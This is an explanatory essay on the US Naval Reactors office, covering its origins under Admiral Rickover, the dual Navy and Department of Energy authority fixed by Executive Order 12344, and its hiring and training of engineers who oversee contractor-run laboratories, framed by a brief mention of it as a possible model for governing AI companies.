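# Naval Reactors: how a small government office controls contractor-run laboratories, and whether AI could be governed the same way

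## What Naval Reactors is and what it controls

Naval Reactors is the United States government office in charge of the nuclear reactors that power the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers. It is part of both the Navy and the Department of Energy, and an admiral heads it. It is responsible for every stage of the work, from research on reactor fuel through design, construction, testing, operation and repair to the disposal of worn-out reactors, and it is also responsible for training crews. The office and its laboratories, shipyards and schools together make up the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, though official documents often use the two names interchangeably.

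A private company employs most of the people who design these reactors. Nearly 8,000 engineers, scientists, technicians and support staff worked at its two main laboratories, Bettis near Pittsburgh and Knolls in upstate New York, in December 2024, according to the program's overview of itself (Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, 2025). According to the same overview, a small headquarters staff in Washington makes all the major technical decisions. The exact size of that staff is harder to establish. The Department of Energy's budget request, *Naval Reactors FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, provides for 246 federal posts, about one for every 32 laboratory employees, and some of those posts are in the field office that oversees the laboratories. The real ratio must be less lopsided because the 246 leave out the people whom the Navy pays, but the contractor's engineers still far outnumber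 the officials who judge their work.

A small government office that oversees contractor-run laboratories could easily end up approving whatever the contractors propose. Naval Reactors is worth studying mainly for how it has tried to avoid this, which is also why some people have proposed it as a model for governing companies that develop advanced AI.

The claim that headquarters decides everything major deserves some caution because it comes from the program itself. *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*, a web page from the contractor-run Naval Nuclear Laboratory, repeats the claim almost word for word, so the page is hardly independent confirmation. Neither text defines "major". According to both, headquarters engineers set the standards and specifications, the contractors' engineers do the research and detailed engineering, and government representatives stationed at the laboratories, shipyards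 and main contractors monitor the work.

### The plant, the prototype and the laboratory

All the reactors in the fleet today are pressurized-water reactors. Uranium atoms split in the reactor core and give off heat, which is absorbed by water flowing through the core. High pressure keeps this water from boiling. Pumps drive it through steam generators, where its heat passes across a watertight boundary and boils a second circuit of water at much lower pressure. The steam spins both the propulsion turbines, which turn the propellers, and the turbine generators, which supply the ship with electricity. It then condenses, and the water returns to the steam generators.

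The two circuits keep radioactive material away from the turbines. Water that passes through the core carries traces of corroded and worn metal, which the reactor makes radioactive, and the closed first circuit contains it. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) lists cobalt-60, with a half-life of 5.3 years, as the most common of the longer-lived radioactive products. No step in the process uses air, so a nuclear submarine can stay down for about as long as the food lasts. Older submarines ran on batteries under water and had to come up within hours to recharge them.

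Unlike a power station on land, a naval reactor plant must also survive battle shock, run quietly, change power quickly and often, and sit close to a crew that has no scientists aboard to help. Its fuel also has to last. The first core of Nautilus, the first nuclear-powered submarine, lasted about 62,000 miles, while the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program says present cores last over a million. The reactor plant of a Virginia-class attack submarine should run for the ship's planned 33-year life without refueling. A core that stays in place that long leaves few chances to correct a mistake, which gives the government a strong reason to settle the design before construction starts.

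Building a prototype, a full-scale propulsion plant on land, helps Naval Reactors find mistakes early. The first, S1W, stood in the Idaho desert inside a submarine hull, with a tank of 300,000 gallons of water around it to imitate the sea. It reached criticality, the point at which the chain reaction sustains itself, on March 30, 1953. In June it ran at full power for 96 hours, long enough to simulate a submerged crossing of the Atlantic, and in late 1955 it ran at full power for 66 days without stopping. More than 13,000 operators also trained on it before it shut down in 1989. The present prototype is likewise used for both testing and training. According to the Department of Energy, it is used to test materials, components and new designs under real operating conditions, and it gives crews a "ship-like" platform on which to learn.

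Bettis and Knolls are government-owned, contractor-operated laboratories. The government owns the sites and equipment, and a company, called the management contractor, employs the staff and runs daily operations. This differs both from ordinary purchasing, where a firm develops a product in its own plant and then offers it for sale, and from a government laboratory staffed by civil servants. Both laboratories work only on naval propulsion, so their engineers in effect have one customer. The laboratories can stay in place when the contractor changes. Westinghouse first ran Bettis and General Electric first ran Knolls, and Fluor Marine Propulsion now runs both.

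### From Oak Ridge to the present office

In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, and gave it sole responsibility for developing atomic energy. The Navy wanted reactors for its ships but had no authority to develop them alone. That year it sent a few officers and civilians to the atomic laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to learn reactor technology. One of them was Captain Hyman Rickover, a Polish-born electrical engineer who during the war had headed the electrical section of the Bureau of Ships, which was responsible for ship design. Clare (2026), in the admiring essay *Hyman Rickover and the Birth of Nuclear Power*, describes him as very energetic and famously difficult, and writes that his superiors, above all Rear Admiral Earle Mills, protected him from the many people he had offended.

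Nobody yet had the technology to build and run a nuclear power plant aboard a ship, though theories of nuclear power existed by then. Rickover returned to Washington and argued for a naval program at every opportunity. On August 4, 1948, the Navy set up a Nuclear Power Branch inside the Bureau of Ships with Rickover at its head. The program's age is counted from that date. By early 1949 he also held a post in the Atomic Energy Commission's reactor division.

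Events then moved quickly:

- In December 1948 the Commission hired Westinghouse to design, build and test the S1W prototype, and in 1949 Rickover's organization contracted with the company to develop Bettis.
- In August 1949 the Navy's top officer set January 1955 as the date by which a nuclear submarine plant should be ready for sea.
- In 1950 General Electric began work at Knolls on a second type of reactor, which used liquid metal in place of water.
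- In August 1951 the Electric Boat shipyard in Connecticut started to build Nautilus.
- On January 17, 1955, Nautilus put to sea and signaled that it was under way on nuclear power.

The project therefore met the deadline set in 1949 to the month, partly because the steps overlapped. President Truman laid the keel of Nautilus in June 1952, nine months before the prototype of its reactor had produced any power. If the prototype had failed, the Navy would have had a half-built submarine and no engine for it. The engineers had to commit to much of the design based on calculations and component tests, and somebody in the government had to be able to tell whether the calculations were good.

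Rickover ran the program for more than 33 years, until the end of January 1982, and an executive order dated the next day put the office's powers in writing. Clare calls him the singular figure of nuclear power, which raises the question of whether the arrangement depended on him personally. Seven directors have followed him, including the current one, Admiral William Houston, and the program says its basic organization, responsibilities and technical discipline have stayed the same throughout.

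Naval Reactors' civilian parent agency has changed several times. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s, and the program moved briefly to a successor agency, then to the Department of Energy, founded in 1977. In 2000 it became part of the National Nuclear Security Administration, an agency within the Department that is also responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The director of Naval Reactors is one of the agency's deputy administrators and also keeps his position in the Navy.

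### The parts of the program today

For 2027 the Department of Energy asks Congress for $2.39 billion for Naval Reactors. Of this, $71.8 million, or 3 percent, would cover pay, training, travel and equipment for the federal staff at headquarters in Washington and in the field office. The rest would go to reactor development, running the sites, spent fuel, cleanup and new buildings. The Navy budgets separately for its share of the work, so these sums are only part of the program's cost.

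The laboratory side is the Naval Nuclear Laboratory, which has four sites. *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Tyson, 2026) lists the year radioactive work for the program began at each.

| Site | Radioactive work since | Main work now |
|---|---|---|
| Bettis, Pennsylvania | 1950 | Research and engineering |
| Knolls, New York | 1950 | Research and engineering |
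| Naval Reactors Facility, Idaho | 1953 | Handling and examination of spent fuel; two inactive prototypes |
| Kesselring, New York | 1955 | One working prototype, one inactive and without fuel |

The program once had several prototypes, but only one still runs. Houston (2026), in *Statement of Admiral William Houston*, told a Senate subcommittee in April that training on it had resumed after a refueling overhaul of several years. He also reported that the S1W site had been cleared and returned to the program. This is what officials mean by "cradle-to-grave" responsibility. Houston put the program's environmental liabilities at about $7 billion, much of it for demolishing old buildings.

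The Idaho site handles fuel at the end of its life, but it also helps headquarters control design by providing a physical check on the designers' calculations. Engineers there take apart spent cores and compare their condition with what the designers predicted, often decades earlier. If the predictions were too cautious, the office can allow a ship to serve longer. Houston warned that without the ability to carry out these examinations, the Navy might have to restrict how its present ships operate when problems come up.

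The program also worked with the Duquesne Light Company to develop a civilian power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which opened in 1957. Mueller and colleagues describe it as the world's first full-scale nuclear plant meant solely to generate electricity. According to the program, the station's pressurized-water design became the model for most commercial stations.

Bechtel Plant Machinery, a contractor separate from the laboratories, buys the large components and checks their quality. Private manufacturers around the country design this equipment in detail and make it. Heavy parts take four to eight years of machining, welding, heat treatment and inspection, so a late order or a flaw found late can delay a ship for a long time.

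Six shipyards work on the finished plants. Two private yards, Electric Boat in Connecticut and Newport News in Virginia, build all the nuclear-powered ships. Those two and four public yards, at Norfolk, Portsmouth, Pearl Harbor and Puget Sound, overhaul, repair, refuel and retire them. The 2025 overview gives the six yards about 70,000 employees. A Naval Nuclear Laboratory page gives about 50,000, but that figure is probably out of date, since the page cites "nearly seven decades" of experience and the overview cites more than 75 years. Headquarters sets the nuclear standards regardless of who owns the site, whether it is a Navy yard, a government-owned laboratory run by a company, or a wholly private factory or yard.

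All this serves a fleet that had most of the program's 97 operating reactors in December 2024. A year later, the Navy was operating 69 nuclear submarines, 12 nuclear carriers and 3 moored training ships, according to Mueller and colleagues' report on radioactive waste. There are more reactors than ships because some ships, such as Nimitz-class carriers, have two. Published totals differ by a few between documents (the 2027 budget request plans for 96 reactor plants), and so do figures for the fleet's share of the Navy. The overview gives nearly half of the Navy's major combat ships, while the budget request, which specifies that it counts carriers, submarines and surface combatants, gives "over 35 percent". The program reports that these ships have accumulated more than 7,600 reactor-years and 177 million miles, while the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* gives 179 million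 miles.

The program trains all the sailors who run its reactors at sea. Enlisted recruits begin at a technical school in Charleston, South Carolina. They and the officers then take a 24-week theory course at the Nuclear Power School there, followed by 24 weeks on a working reactor, either at Kesselring or aboard a moored training ship. The newest training ships are converted attack submarines. Everyone must qualify on a working reactor before joining a crew, and then qualify again on the new ship. Headquarters sets the exam that officers must pass to qualify as engineering officers, and it teaches the course that every captain of a nuclear-powered ship must complete before taking command.

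## Giving one official authority in two agencies

The head of Naval Reactors holds posts in both the Navy and the Department of Energy, so headquarters can examine Navy officers and also direct the department's laboratories. This dual authority began in 1949, when Rickover persuaded the Atomic Energy Commission to give him a job in addition to his Navy one. For the next 33 years it depended heavily on his standing with Congress. When he left, a president put it into written rules for the first time, so that it would apply to his successors.

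The two posts solved a problem left by the 1946 law. The Commission controlled reactors and the Navy controlled ships, but a submarine's reactor and hull have to fit each other. According to *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (Duncan, 1990), the Commission designed and developed naval reactors, built the prototypes and owned the laboratories, while the Navy operated the ships and, after the first two submarines, paid for their reactor plants. Either agency could stall the project by declining to do its part, and in the summer of 1948 the Commission nearly did.

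### The refusal of 1948

In December 1947 the Navy's top officer, Admiral Chester Nimitz, signed a letter telling the Bureau of Ships to work with the Commission, and according to War on the Rocks, Rickover persuaded his superiors to make him the go-between. He wanted an industrial company to start designing a submarine reactor at once, but the Commission refused. It preferred to leave the work with the physicists at its Argonne laboratory, near Chicago, and it asked General Electric to move as much effort as possible from the naval reactor to an experimental reactor meant to produce both power and new fuel.

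According to *Nuclear Navy* (Hewlett and Duncan 1974), Rickover next wrote a letter to David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, for Admiral Mills to sign. He wrote that there was "no reasonable hope" that the Commission's methods would produce a nuclear submarine in time, and warned that the Navy would negotiate with companies on its own if the Commission refused to act. Mills signed the letter on August 2, two days before Rickover's new branch formally existed. Rickover also drafted the note informing the Secretary of the Navy and the letter with which the Secretary could send the complaint on to the Secretary of Defense, and he had the signatures within 48 hours.

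According to Yang's *Rickover and Policy Entrepreneurship*, the person who wants a job done normally drafts the policy letters that Navy leaders sign, and then has to fight to get them approved. In this case, a captain's complaint reached the Commission as the position of the whole Navy.

The Navy's threat to proceed alone seems to have been partly a bluff, since it had no authority to develop a reactor without the Commission. But the letter to the Secretary of Defense brought in his assistant for atomic energy, Donald Carpenter, who saw it as his job to prevent conflict between the Commission and the armed services. As a compromise, Carpenter proposed that the Navy delay separate negotiations and that the two agencies choose a company together.

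Before the August 25 meeting to settle this, Rickover worked to remove the Commission's objections. The Commission had argued that General Electric did not want the submarine job, so he obtained a written statement that the company was "willing and anxious" to do it. On the day of the meeting he telephoned Westinghouse, which promised to set up a new department and send six of its best engineers for nuclear training. When the discussion of General Electric stalled, Carpenter steered it toward Westinghouse, and within a week both sides had agreed. Westinghouse later tried to send only two engineers. Rickover reminded the company that he had used its promise to persuade the Commissioners to accept the contract.

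Westinghouse signed on December 10, four months after the first letter, but Rickover had won only part of what he wanted. The contract was with the Commission, and Argonne kept control of the first reactor's fundamental design and the right to approve Westinghouse's working drawings. Rickover worried that laboratory physicists would settle on features that no engineer could make reliable at sea. His Navy post let him push the Commission into hiring a company, but he needed a post inside the Commission to decide what the company built.

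### Two posts and two chains of command

Rickover got a post at the Commission early in 1949. The Commission was setting up a division for reactor development under a physicist, Lawrence Hafstad, and Time's *The Man in Tempo 3* reports that Hafstad agreed, at Rickover's suggestion, to include a Naval Reactors Branch with Rickover in charge. The Navy ordered him to report to the Commission's division for duty and to the Bureau of Ships for "additional duty", which formally made his Navy job the secondary one.

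Rickover could state the Navy's needs as a Navy official and agree to meet them as a Commission official. Time joked that he could write letters to himself and answer them right away, which was close to how the arrangement worked. War on the Rocks credits him with drafting the August 1949 requirement for a nuclear submarine, which the Navy's top officer then signed. Rickover would have to meet that requirement in his Commission job.

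Neither of Rickover's posts was very senior. Duncan writes that in 1957 he headed one of six technical branches in the Commission's reactor division, whose director reported to the general manager, who reported to the five commissioners. In the Navy he was an assistant chief of the Bureau of Ships. His one unusual privilege was that he could go directly to the Secretary of the Navy and deal with anyone in the service on nuclear propulsion. His strength came from holding both posts, because a superior in one agency controlled only half of his work.

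Rickover also used his Commission post to get around the limits of his Navy one. His staff had been testing the crew of each nuclear ship every two years, but by the mid-1960s there were too many ships. Experienced fleet officers were the obvious substitutes, but Rickover was an engineering specialist and had no naval authority over officers who commanded at sea. His aide William Wegner found a solution in the Commission's duty to make sure that reactors had safe operators. Boards of nuclear-trained fleet officers would examine the crews, but Rickover would choose every board member and receive a copy of every report. If a ship did badly, its captain had to explain why to Rickover in writing. Duncan does not describe an outright refusal by the Navy here, so the episode is weaker evidence of a clash than the fight of 1948. It does show that a civilian safety duty gave Rickover influence over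 officers he could not command.

Rickover defended the double post on principle. In 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island power station, he told a House subcommittee that dividing responsibility for nuclear power between one man in the Commission and another in the Navy would not have worked. He said the same of putting one Commission official in charge of the program and another in charge of its laboratories. He argued that when something went wrong, there had to be one identifiable person who was responsible.

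### The alliance with Congress

The Navy could still get rid of Rickover through its ordinary promotion rules, and it nearly did. It passed him over for rear admiral in July 1951 and again in July 1952, which meant he would have to retire in 1953. The Navy said that other captains were better suited to the few vacancies and that several of them could run the reactor program. Duncan adds that Rickover had made enemies throughout his career with remarks they did not forget.

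Military promotions need the Senate's consent, which it usually gave without much thought. In 1953 it withheld approval of the Navy's whole list of new admirals, and the press took up Rickover's case. Nobody on the list could be promoted until the matter was settled, so the Secretary of the Navy, Robert Anderson, ordered a special selection board. Rickover won his promotion on July 1, the month after the prototype's simulated Atlantic crossing. The Senate influenced the decision by making it too damaging for the Navy to retire him, but some officers also thought he deserved the rank.

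Congress kept intervening after that. It secured his promotion to vice admiral in 1958, stopped the Navy from retiring him under its regulations in January 1964, and forced his promotion to full admiral in December 1973. From 1964 he stayed on through reappointments every two years. Duncan writes that reappointment was never absolutely certain, although he was reappointed every time for 18 years.

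Members of Congress had good reason to back Rickover, since his ships worked and went to sea. Edward Beach, a retired submarine captain who wrote the foreword to Duncan's book, recalls that Rickover also treated legislators with a deference he never showed the Navy or industry. In return, Congress gave him what his staff called a shield. When it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, the laws creating the two successor agencies kept naval propulsion under civilian control, so the Navy could not absorb the whole program. Rickover's staff also checked official job descriptions line by line for any wording that might reduce his powers.

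Rickover was fairly safe from his superiors as long as Congress believed in his results. But a serious reactor accident could have lost him the support that kept him in office, and he and his advisers were wary of starting fights they might lose.

### The order of 1982, clause by clause

President Reagan's Executive Order 12344 took effect on February 1, 1982, the day Rickover's successor started. The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* prints the order, whose stated purposes include "preserving the basic structure, policies, and practices" of the program. Most of the order seems to describe what Rickover had already set up.

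Sections 1 and 2 define a single program with one unit in the Department of Energy and another in the Navy, and require the same person to head both. That person must be "qualified by reason of technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion" and may be a civilian or a serving or retired naval officer. The experience requirement keeps out political appointees who know nothing about reactors, but it also means nearly every plausible candidate will have learned the work inside the program.

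Under section 3, the Secretary of Energy and the Secretary of the Navy, who acts through the Secretary of Defense, must each get the president's approval to appoint the director. The term is eight years. The two secretaries must agree to end it early or extend it, so the Secretary of the Navy cannot dismiss the director alone. Section 4 addresses the promotion problem of 1953 by requiring that a naval officer who becomes director "shall be nominated for the grade of Admiral". The director no longer has to win the rank from a board of rivals, although the Senate must still confirm it.

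Section 5 lists the director's powers in the Department of Energy, starting with "direct supervision" of Bettis and Knolls, the prototypes and the Idaho facility that handles used reactor cores. The director is also responsible for:

- every technical stage of a propulsion plant's life, from research and design to final disposal;
- reactor safety and radiation control, including "prescribing and enforcing standards and regulations";
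- training, with a say in choosing the people who supervise, operate or maintain the plants;
- administration, including security, purchasing and money.

Sections 7 and 8 give the same person very similar powers in the Navy. The two descriptions of the technical work are almost word for word the same, except that one has "acquisition" where the other has "procurement". If two people held the posts, this overlap would probably cause disputes about who decides. Because one person holds both, a contractor or another official cannot claim that a decision belongs to somebody else. The main exception to the overlap is supervision of the Bettis and Knolls laboratories, which appears only among the Energy powers. A director who lost the Energy post would therefore keep wide authority over the Navy's reactors but lose direct control of the people who design them.

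The remaining clauses set out whom the director reports to and whom he can approach directly. In the Department of Energy, he was to rank as a deputy assistant secretary and report through the assistant secretary for nuclear energy. That is a modest rank in a large department, but Section 6 makes up for it by giving him "direct access" to the Secretary. Section 9 has him report directly to the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's top officer, and gives him direct access to the Secretary of the Navy. He can also go directly to the people who operate and maintain the plants. Intermediate officials can argue with the director, but they cannot stop him from taking his case to either Secretary or the Chief of Naval Operations.

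### Why Congress made the order permanent

A later president could have revoked the executive order without Congress. In October 1984 Congress prevented this by enacting what is now section 2511 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, which keeps the order's provisions in force "until changed by law". Changing the director's term, powers or dual role has since required an act of Congress.

The next threat was a 1999 law that created the National Nuclear Security Administration, in response to trouble at the weapons laboratories, and put Naval Reactors inside it. But the director kept all the responsibilities that the 1982 order had given him. Section 2406 preserves the order "notwithstanding any other provision" of the 1999 law, except where section 2406 itself changes it.

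If a general rule in that law conflicts with a power in the order, the order takes precedence. For example, the agency's administrator cannot use the general rules to give another office supervision of Bettis or to take over setting reactor safety standards. These protections fall well short of making the director independent of the Department of Energy. The director remains one of its officials, and the Department still asks Congress for the laboratories' funding.

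### Personal power and the office that replaced it

Beach raises a serious objection to all this in his foreword, although he admired Rickover and the book he was introducing is an admiring one. He had helped Rickover in the 1940s against the wishes of his own superiors, and he later commanded a nuclear submarine. Yet he calls Rickover "a law unto himself" and compares him to a tyrant who took no account of his own failing powers. According to Beach, Rickover got rid of each possible successor as soon as one emerged, and industry feared him because he controlled huge sums in contracts. The Navy lost every fight with him and finally just waited for him to retire or die.

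The objection concerns Rickover's accountability as well as his manners. He had two superiors, each responsible for half his job, and Congress would overrule either of them, so nobody in the executive branch could easily tell him to stop. According to Duncan, who worked in his office for years and came to regard him as a great man, Rickover thought of himself as answerable to the whole nation. But that sense of responsibility did not take the place of a boss, and Congress could not inspect his technical decisions every day.

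Late in 1981 John Lehman, the Secretary of the Navy, abruptly announced that Rickover would not get another two-year reappointment. Lehman gave "actuarial" reasons, meaning that Rickover was about to turn 82. (He censured Rickover in 1985 for accepting gifts from a shipbuilder, but that was a separate matter.) This showed that Rickover could be removed, but it is not very reassuring, since the Navy had first tried to retire him about 30 years earlier and the stated reason in the end was his age rather than anything he had done.

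Duncan answers that the program had become an institution by then. The Navy and the Department of Energy jointly chose Admiral Kinnaird McKee, a submarine officer whom Rickover had selected for nuclear training and who had spent two years at headquarters in the 1960s. McKee promised Congress that he would not lower the program's standards, and two years later nearly all of Rickover's senior staff were still there. This was early evidence, and a new director could hardly have promised anything else. The job has since passed through seven directors under the same written powers, which is more persuasive evidence.

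Although the order weakened the director in some ways, it also gave the position more formal security than Rickover had. Rickover needed a renewal every two years, whereas his successors have eight-year terms and lose the job early only if two cabinet-level officials agree. But the end of a term now forces a decision about who should hold the job, and the powers pass to the next director whether or not that person has friends in Congress. The two secretaries can also extend the term beyond eight years.

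The order also left the director with nearly the same power Rickover had both to develop the reactors and to set and enforce their safety rules. That combination would worry people in most industries. Under Rickover, outsiders did some checking. The Commission's committee of reactor safety experts examined his designs, and he told Congress in 1979 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian reactors, also independently reviewed parts of the program. Executive Order 12344 requires no such review.

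## Staffing and training a government office that can judge engineers

The director's legal powers would be of little use if nobody on his staff could tell a good design from a bad one. The contractors' engineers do the detailed work and usually know it best, so headquarters can overrule them sensibly only if it has its own engineers who can follow the calculations and find the weak points. Government agencies have trouble keeping such engineers when they pay companies to do most of their technical work.

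### The smart buyer problem

A smart buyer is a government customer with enough expertise to specify, judge and refuse what contractors offer. Contracting out tends to erode this expertise, because engineers learn to judge designs largely by working on them. Once a company has taken over the design work, the agency's experienced engineers leave or become administrators, and their replacements never get the practice. The agency can still check whether a report arrived on time and within budget, but it has to rely on the company that wrote the report to tell it whether the contents are right.

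When Rickover set up his branch in 1948, the Navy was moving design work out of Washington. According to Hewlett and Duncan, the war had convinced senior officers in the Bureau of Ships, including Rickover's protector Admiral Mills, that the bureau could no longer design such varied and complicated ships there. They wanted the shipyards and field offices to do most of the design and purchasing, while the bureau issued directives, approved general plans and supervised. Officers would do technical work in their junior years and manage in their senior ones, so those with the most authority would have been away from engineering the longest. The Atomic Energy Commission had gone further and largely let its laboratories define their own research programs.

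Rickover accepted that the yards and laboratories had to do most of the design work, but he insisted on controlling it tightly. During the war he had built a staff in the Navy's electrical section that could exercise that control, and he set out to build another.

Krahn's *Naval Reactors (NR)* calls this approach "technical direction" and contrasts it with the "management oversight" practiced by the Department of Energy and its predecessors. Krahn is a former Naval Reactors engineer, so he is hardly neutral, but he explains why the office thinks its engineers must be as good as the contractors' best. Weaker engineers would have to rely too much on the laboratories' proposals. They would also fail to notice when a laboratory was weak in some field, which the laboratory may not know or may prefer not to mention, and they would be unable to make it improve.

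The early production of zirconium allows a rough comparison of the two approaches. This metal can enclose reactor fuel because it withstands high temperatures and lets neutrons through. Yang writes in *Rickover's Lessons* that by 1949 the world had produced only about a shoebox of pure zirconium. The Commission invited private companies to bid for a contract to make more, but none managed to scale up. After a year's delay, Rickover got permission for Bettis to make the metal with help from the federal Bureau of Mines, and he opened the work to industry only once the process was reliable. Yang credits Rickover's close supervision. That may be right, but moving the work from private suppliers to a government-owned laboratory could also explain some of the difference.

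### How many people headquarters has

Rickover had very few people at first. In the summer of 1948, only three members of the team that had studied with him at Oak Ridge were still in the Bureau of Ships, and two more men were setting up an office in Pittsburgh. By 1980, the Washington office had 359 people, according to Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy*. The counts below cover different groups, so they are a better guide to the office's scale than to its growth.

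| Date | Government staff | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1948 | 5, besides Rickover | Three in Washington and two in Pittsburgh |
| 1980 | 359 | The Washington office, including financial, naval and clerical staff |
| 2027 (requested) | 246 | Department of Energy posts in Washington and the field office, without the people the Navy pays |

The ratio of one to 32 given earlier exaggerates the imbalance because it counts only the 246 Department of Energy posts. If the Washington office were still as large as in 1980, it would have one person for about every 22 of the laboratories' nearly 8,000 employees. This is only a rough check, because it compares staff numbers more than 40 years apart and counts clerks as well as engineers in both places. On either count, the government has far too few engineers to redo the laboratories' work, so they have to know which parts of it to examine.

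Rickover made individual engineers responsible for particular parts of the plant. Duncan lists 13 technical divisions for 1980, including one that dealt only with reactor-plant valves and others for refueling, materials, or instruments and controls. Six project managers coordinated the work, each for a particular group of ships, the land-based plants or the shipyards. Almost all had served as Rickover's representative at a shipyard, where they had seen how the components fitted into a whole ship.

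Rickover liked to claim that he had no organization. His official chart was a single square with his job title in it. In 1980 he issued a more elaborate chart with every square labeled in Chinese characters.

### Hiring by interview

Krahn writes that the office's early screening was inadequate, that it had inherited some staff it could not screen at all, and that it had to let some people go. Rickover then made personal interviews the center of the hiring process. Applicants first see three senior headquarters staff from different divisions, who may be officers or civilians. The director, whom the staff call "the Admiral", then interviews each applicant and decides whether to hire them.

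The first three interviews are mostly technical. The interviewers know the candidate's school, class rank, and grades in courses they think show analytical ability. They may ask the candidate to solve a calculus problem, explain a principle of thermodynamics or chemistry, or describe something from his or her own studies. They also ask about world affairs and hobbies, because the office does not want people who know only their textbooks. Krahn lists intelligence, forcefulness and common sense as the most important qualities. Forcefulness matters because a headquarters engineer in his or her twenties may have to tell a laboratory manager with decades of experience that a design is not good enough.

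Rickover and his senior staff spent whole days on interviews and postponed them only for urgent duties, such as a new ship's first sea trials. Rickover even interviewed the recent graduates who would teach subjects like mathematics at the Nuclear Power School.

Rickover first recruited experienced people from the Navy's engineering officers and the atomic laboratories. As the program grew, he turned to new graduates, and officers who wanted a headquarters job had to be in the top tenth of their class at a reputable school. By the 1960s headquarters hired very few experienced engineers from outside and trained nearly all of its own.

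Critics understandably thought the interviews were arbitrary, since the interviewers have no formal criteria or fixed questions. Yang repeats two of the best-known stories about Rickover's own interviews. In one, he seated candidates in a chair with shortened front legs to see whether they kept their composure. In the other, a candidate said he liked hiking, and Rickover told him he could have the job if he brought proof by the next morning that he had climbed nearby Goat Mountain, which turned out to be an artificial peak in a zoo's goat enclosure. The man jumped in, climbed it, had a tourist take his picture and got the job.

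Rickover's superiors also objected to how much power the interviews gave him. No officer could enter the nuclear program without his approval, so he could bar anyone from a growing part of the fleet. In negotiations in 1963, the Navy wanted to trim his authority in return for letting him stay past retirement age. Duncan thinks his way of selecting officers was perhaps the most serious issue in those talks.

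Krahn defends the interviews by arguing that senior engineers know what the work demands and can recognize a person who could do it, and that drawing interviewers from different divisions balances their biases. He also argues that selection matters more than anything that follows, because training cannot make a badly chosen person suitable. He thinks the program's results prove that the method works.

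The results prove less than that, because the candidates were already near the top of their classes and the office gave the successful ones a long and demanding education. A cruder method of selection might have produced a similar staff, and nobody knows how the rejected candidates would have done. The technical interviews are much easier to defend than the stunts. Rickover required reactor operators to follow written procedures word for word, but he hired a man for climbing into a zoo enclosure. That seems a poor way to find a reactor operator, though it might be a reasonable way to find someone who can get around an obstructive bureaucracy. The stories are secondhand, however, and Rickover probably did not treat most candidates like this.

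### Keeping officers and civilians for decades

The Navy's normal career path made it hard for Rickover to keep the people he had chosen. The Navy expected engineering officers to move among ship design, maintenance and purchasing, usually every three or four years. Rickover thought nobody could master a nuclear job that quickly, and he repeatedly won extensions for his officers. But officers who stayed fell behind in the competition for promotion. According to Krahn, they either left Naval Reactors or resigned from the Navy and stayed on as civilians.

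An officer could make that switch without losing standing in the office, because Rickover did not much care whether his staff wore a uniform. One of his first recruits was Jack Kyger, a civilian with a doctorate in chemistry who had worked on uranium processing during the war. Hewlett and Duncan describe staff meetings in which everyone, including Rickover, had to argue their case on technical grounds, whatever their age or rank. Anyone who disagreed had to say so, because Rickover took silence as agreement. Military habits of deference would have been a handicap in these meetings, because they could have kept a young civilian from pointing out an error in a captain's reasoning.

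Many of those who stayed did so for a very long time. When the civilian power station at Shippingport started up with a new type of core in August 1977, Rickover brought three people with him from Washington. Jack Grigg, the head of instrumentation and control, had been there with him for the station's first start-up in 1957. James Vaughan had joined Naval Reactors that year, and Harry Raab, the chief physicist, had begun work at Bettis in 1951. Some of the people judging new designs could therefore remember the arguments over the old ones. Duncan chose these examples to illustrate the program's continuity, however, so they do not show how long the average engineer stayed.

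Krahn and Kim both describe attractions other than pay. Krahn says the chance of a graduate degree drew recruits. Kim (2025), in *Would Admiral Rickover's Method Still Work*, says Rickover handled anything he considered political himself and kept red tape away from his staff, so they were free to do engineering. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program more clearly uses money to keep its crews, offering sailors "generous entry bonuses" and special duty pay.

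### From self-study to the Oak Ridge school

In 1948 few engineers knew much about reactors, so Rickover had to train his staff as well as recruit them. He began with self-study. Hewlett and Duncan describe his plan for three new officers who already had graduate degrees from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They had to master advanced textbooks in physics and engineering, complete special assignments and visit the Commission's sites. The plan came to 854 hours of study at 16 hours a week, or about a year, not counting the visits. The officers also surveyed special materials, summarized technical papers and wrote critiques of other reactor projects. The critiques were useful practice because their job would largely be to find problems in other people's designs.

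Self-study could prepare a handful of people but not a whole office. In January 1949 two of Rickover's officers visited MIT, which already taught naval construction to Navy officers, and found students and faculty interested in nuclear engineering. They proposed adding a survey course in nuclear physics to the program, followed by an extra year of nuclear study for selected graduates. The advanced course began that June. Rickover kept in close touch with his students, expected their theses to be useful to the project and used their reports to suggest changes to the curriculum. Most of the officers he sent in the first two years later held important jobs in the program.

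MIT trained officers, but Rickover also wanted civilian engineers. His staff and Alvin Weinberg, the research director of the laboratory at Oak Ridge, planned a one-year school of reactor technology there. It opened in March 1950 with 20 students, most of whom Rickover had picked. He wanted the course to have more reactor engineering and less nuclear physics than the one he had taken in 1946. His experience with the atomic scientists may have been one reason. According to Kim, Rickover admired them but was dismayed that they were unaware of standards of safety and reliability.

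The Oak Ridge school also trained the contractors. Enrollment soon rose to 120. Within six years, 34 people had completed the course under the sponsorship of Rickover's branch, 22 had come from other parts of the Bureau of Ships and the naval shipyards, and 60 had come from contractors. Rickover talked the Electric Boat shipyard into sending two young engineers to the first class because the yard would probably help build a nuclear submarine, as it later did. Government and company engineers therefore learned the new subject together, and the contractors did not begin with a lead in reactor engineering that the government had to close. An agency trying to regulate an established industry would not have this advantage.

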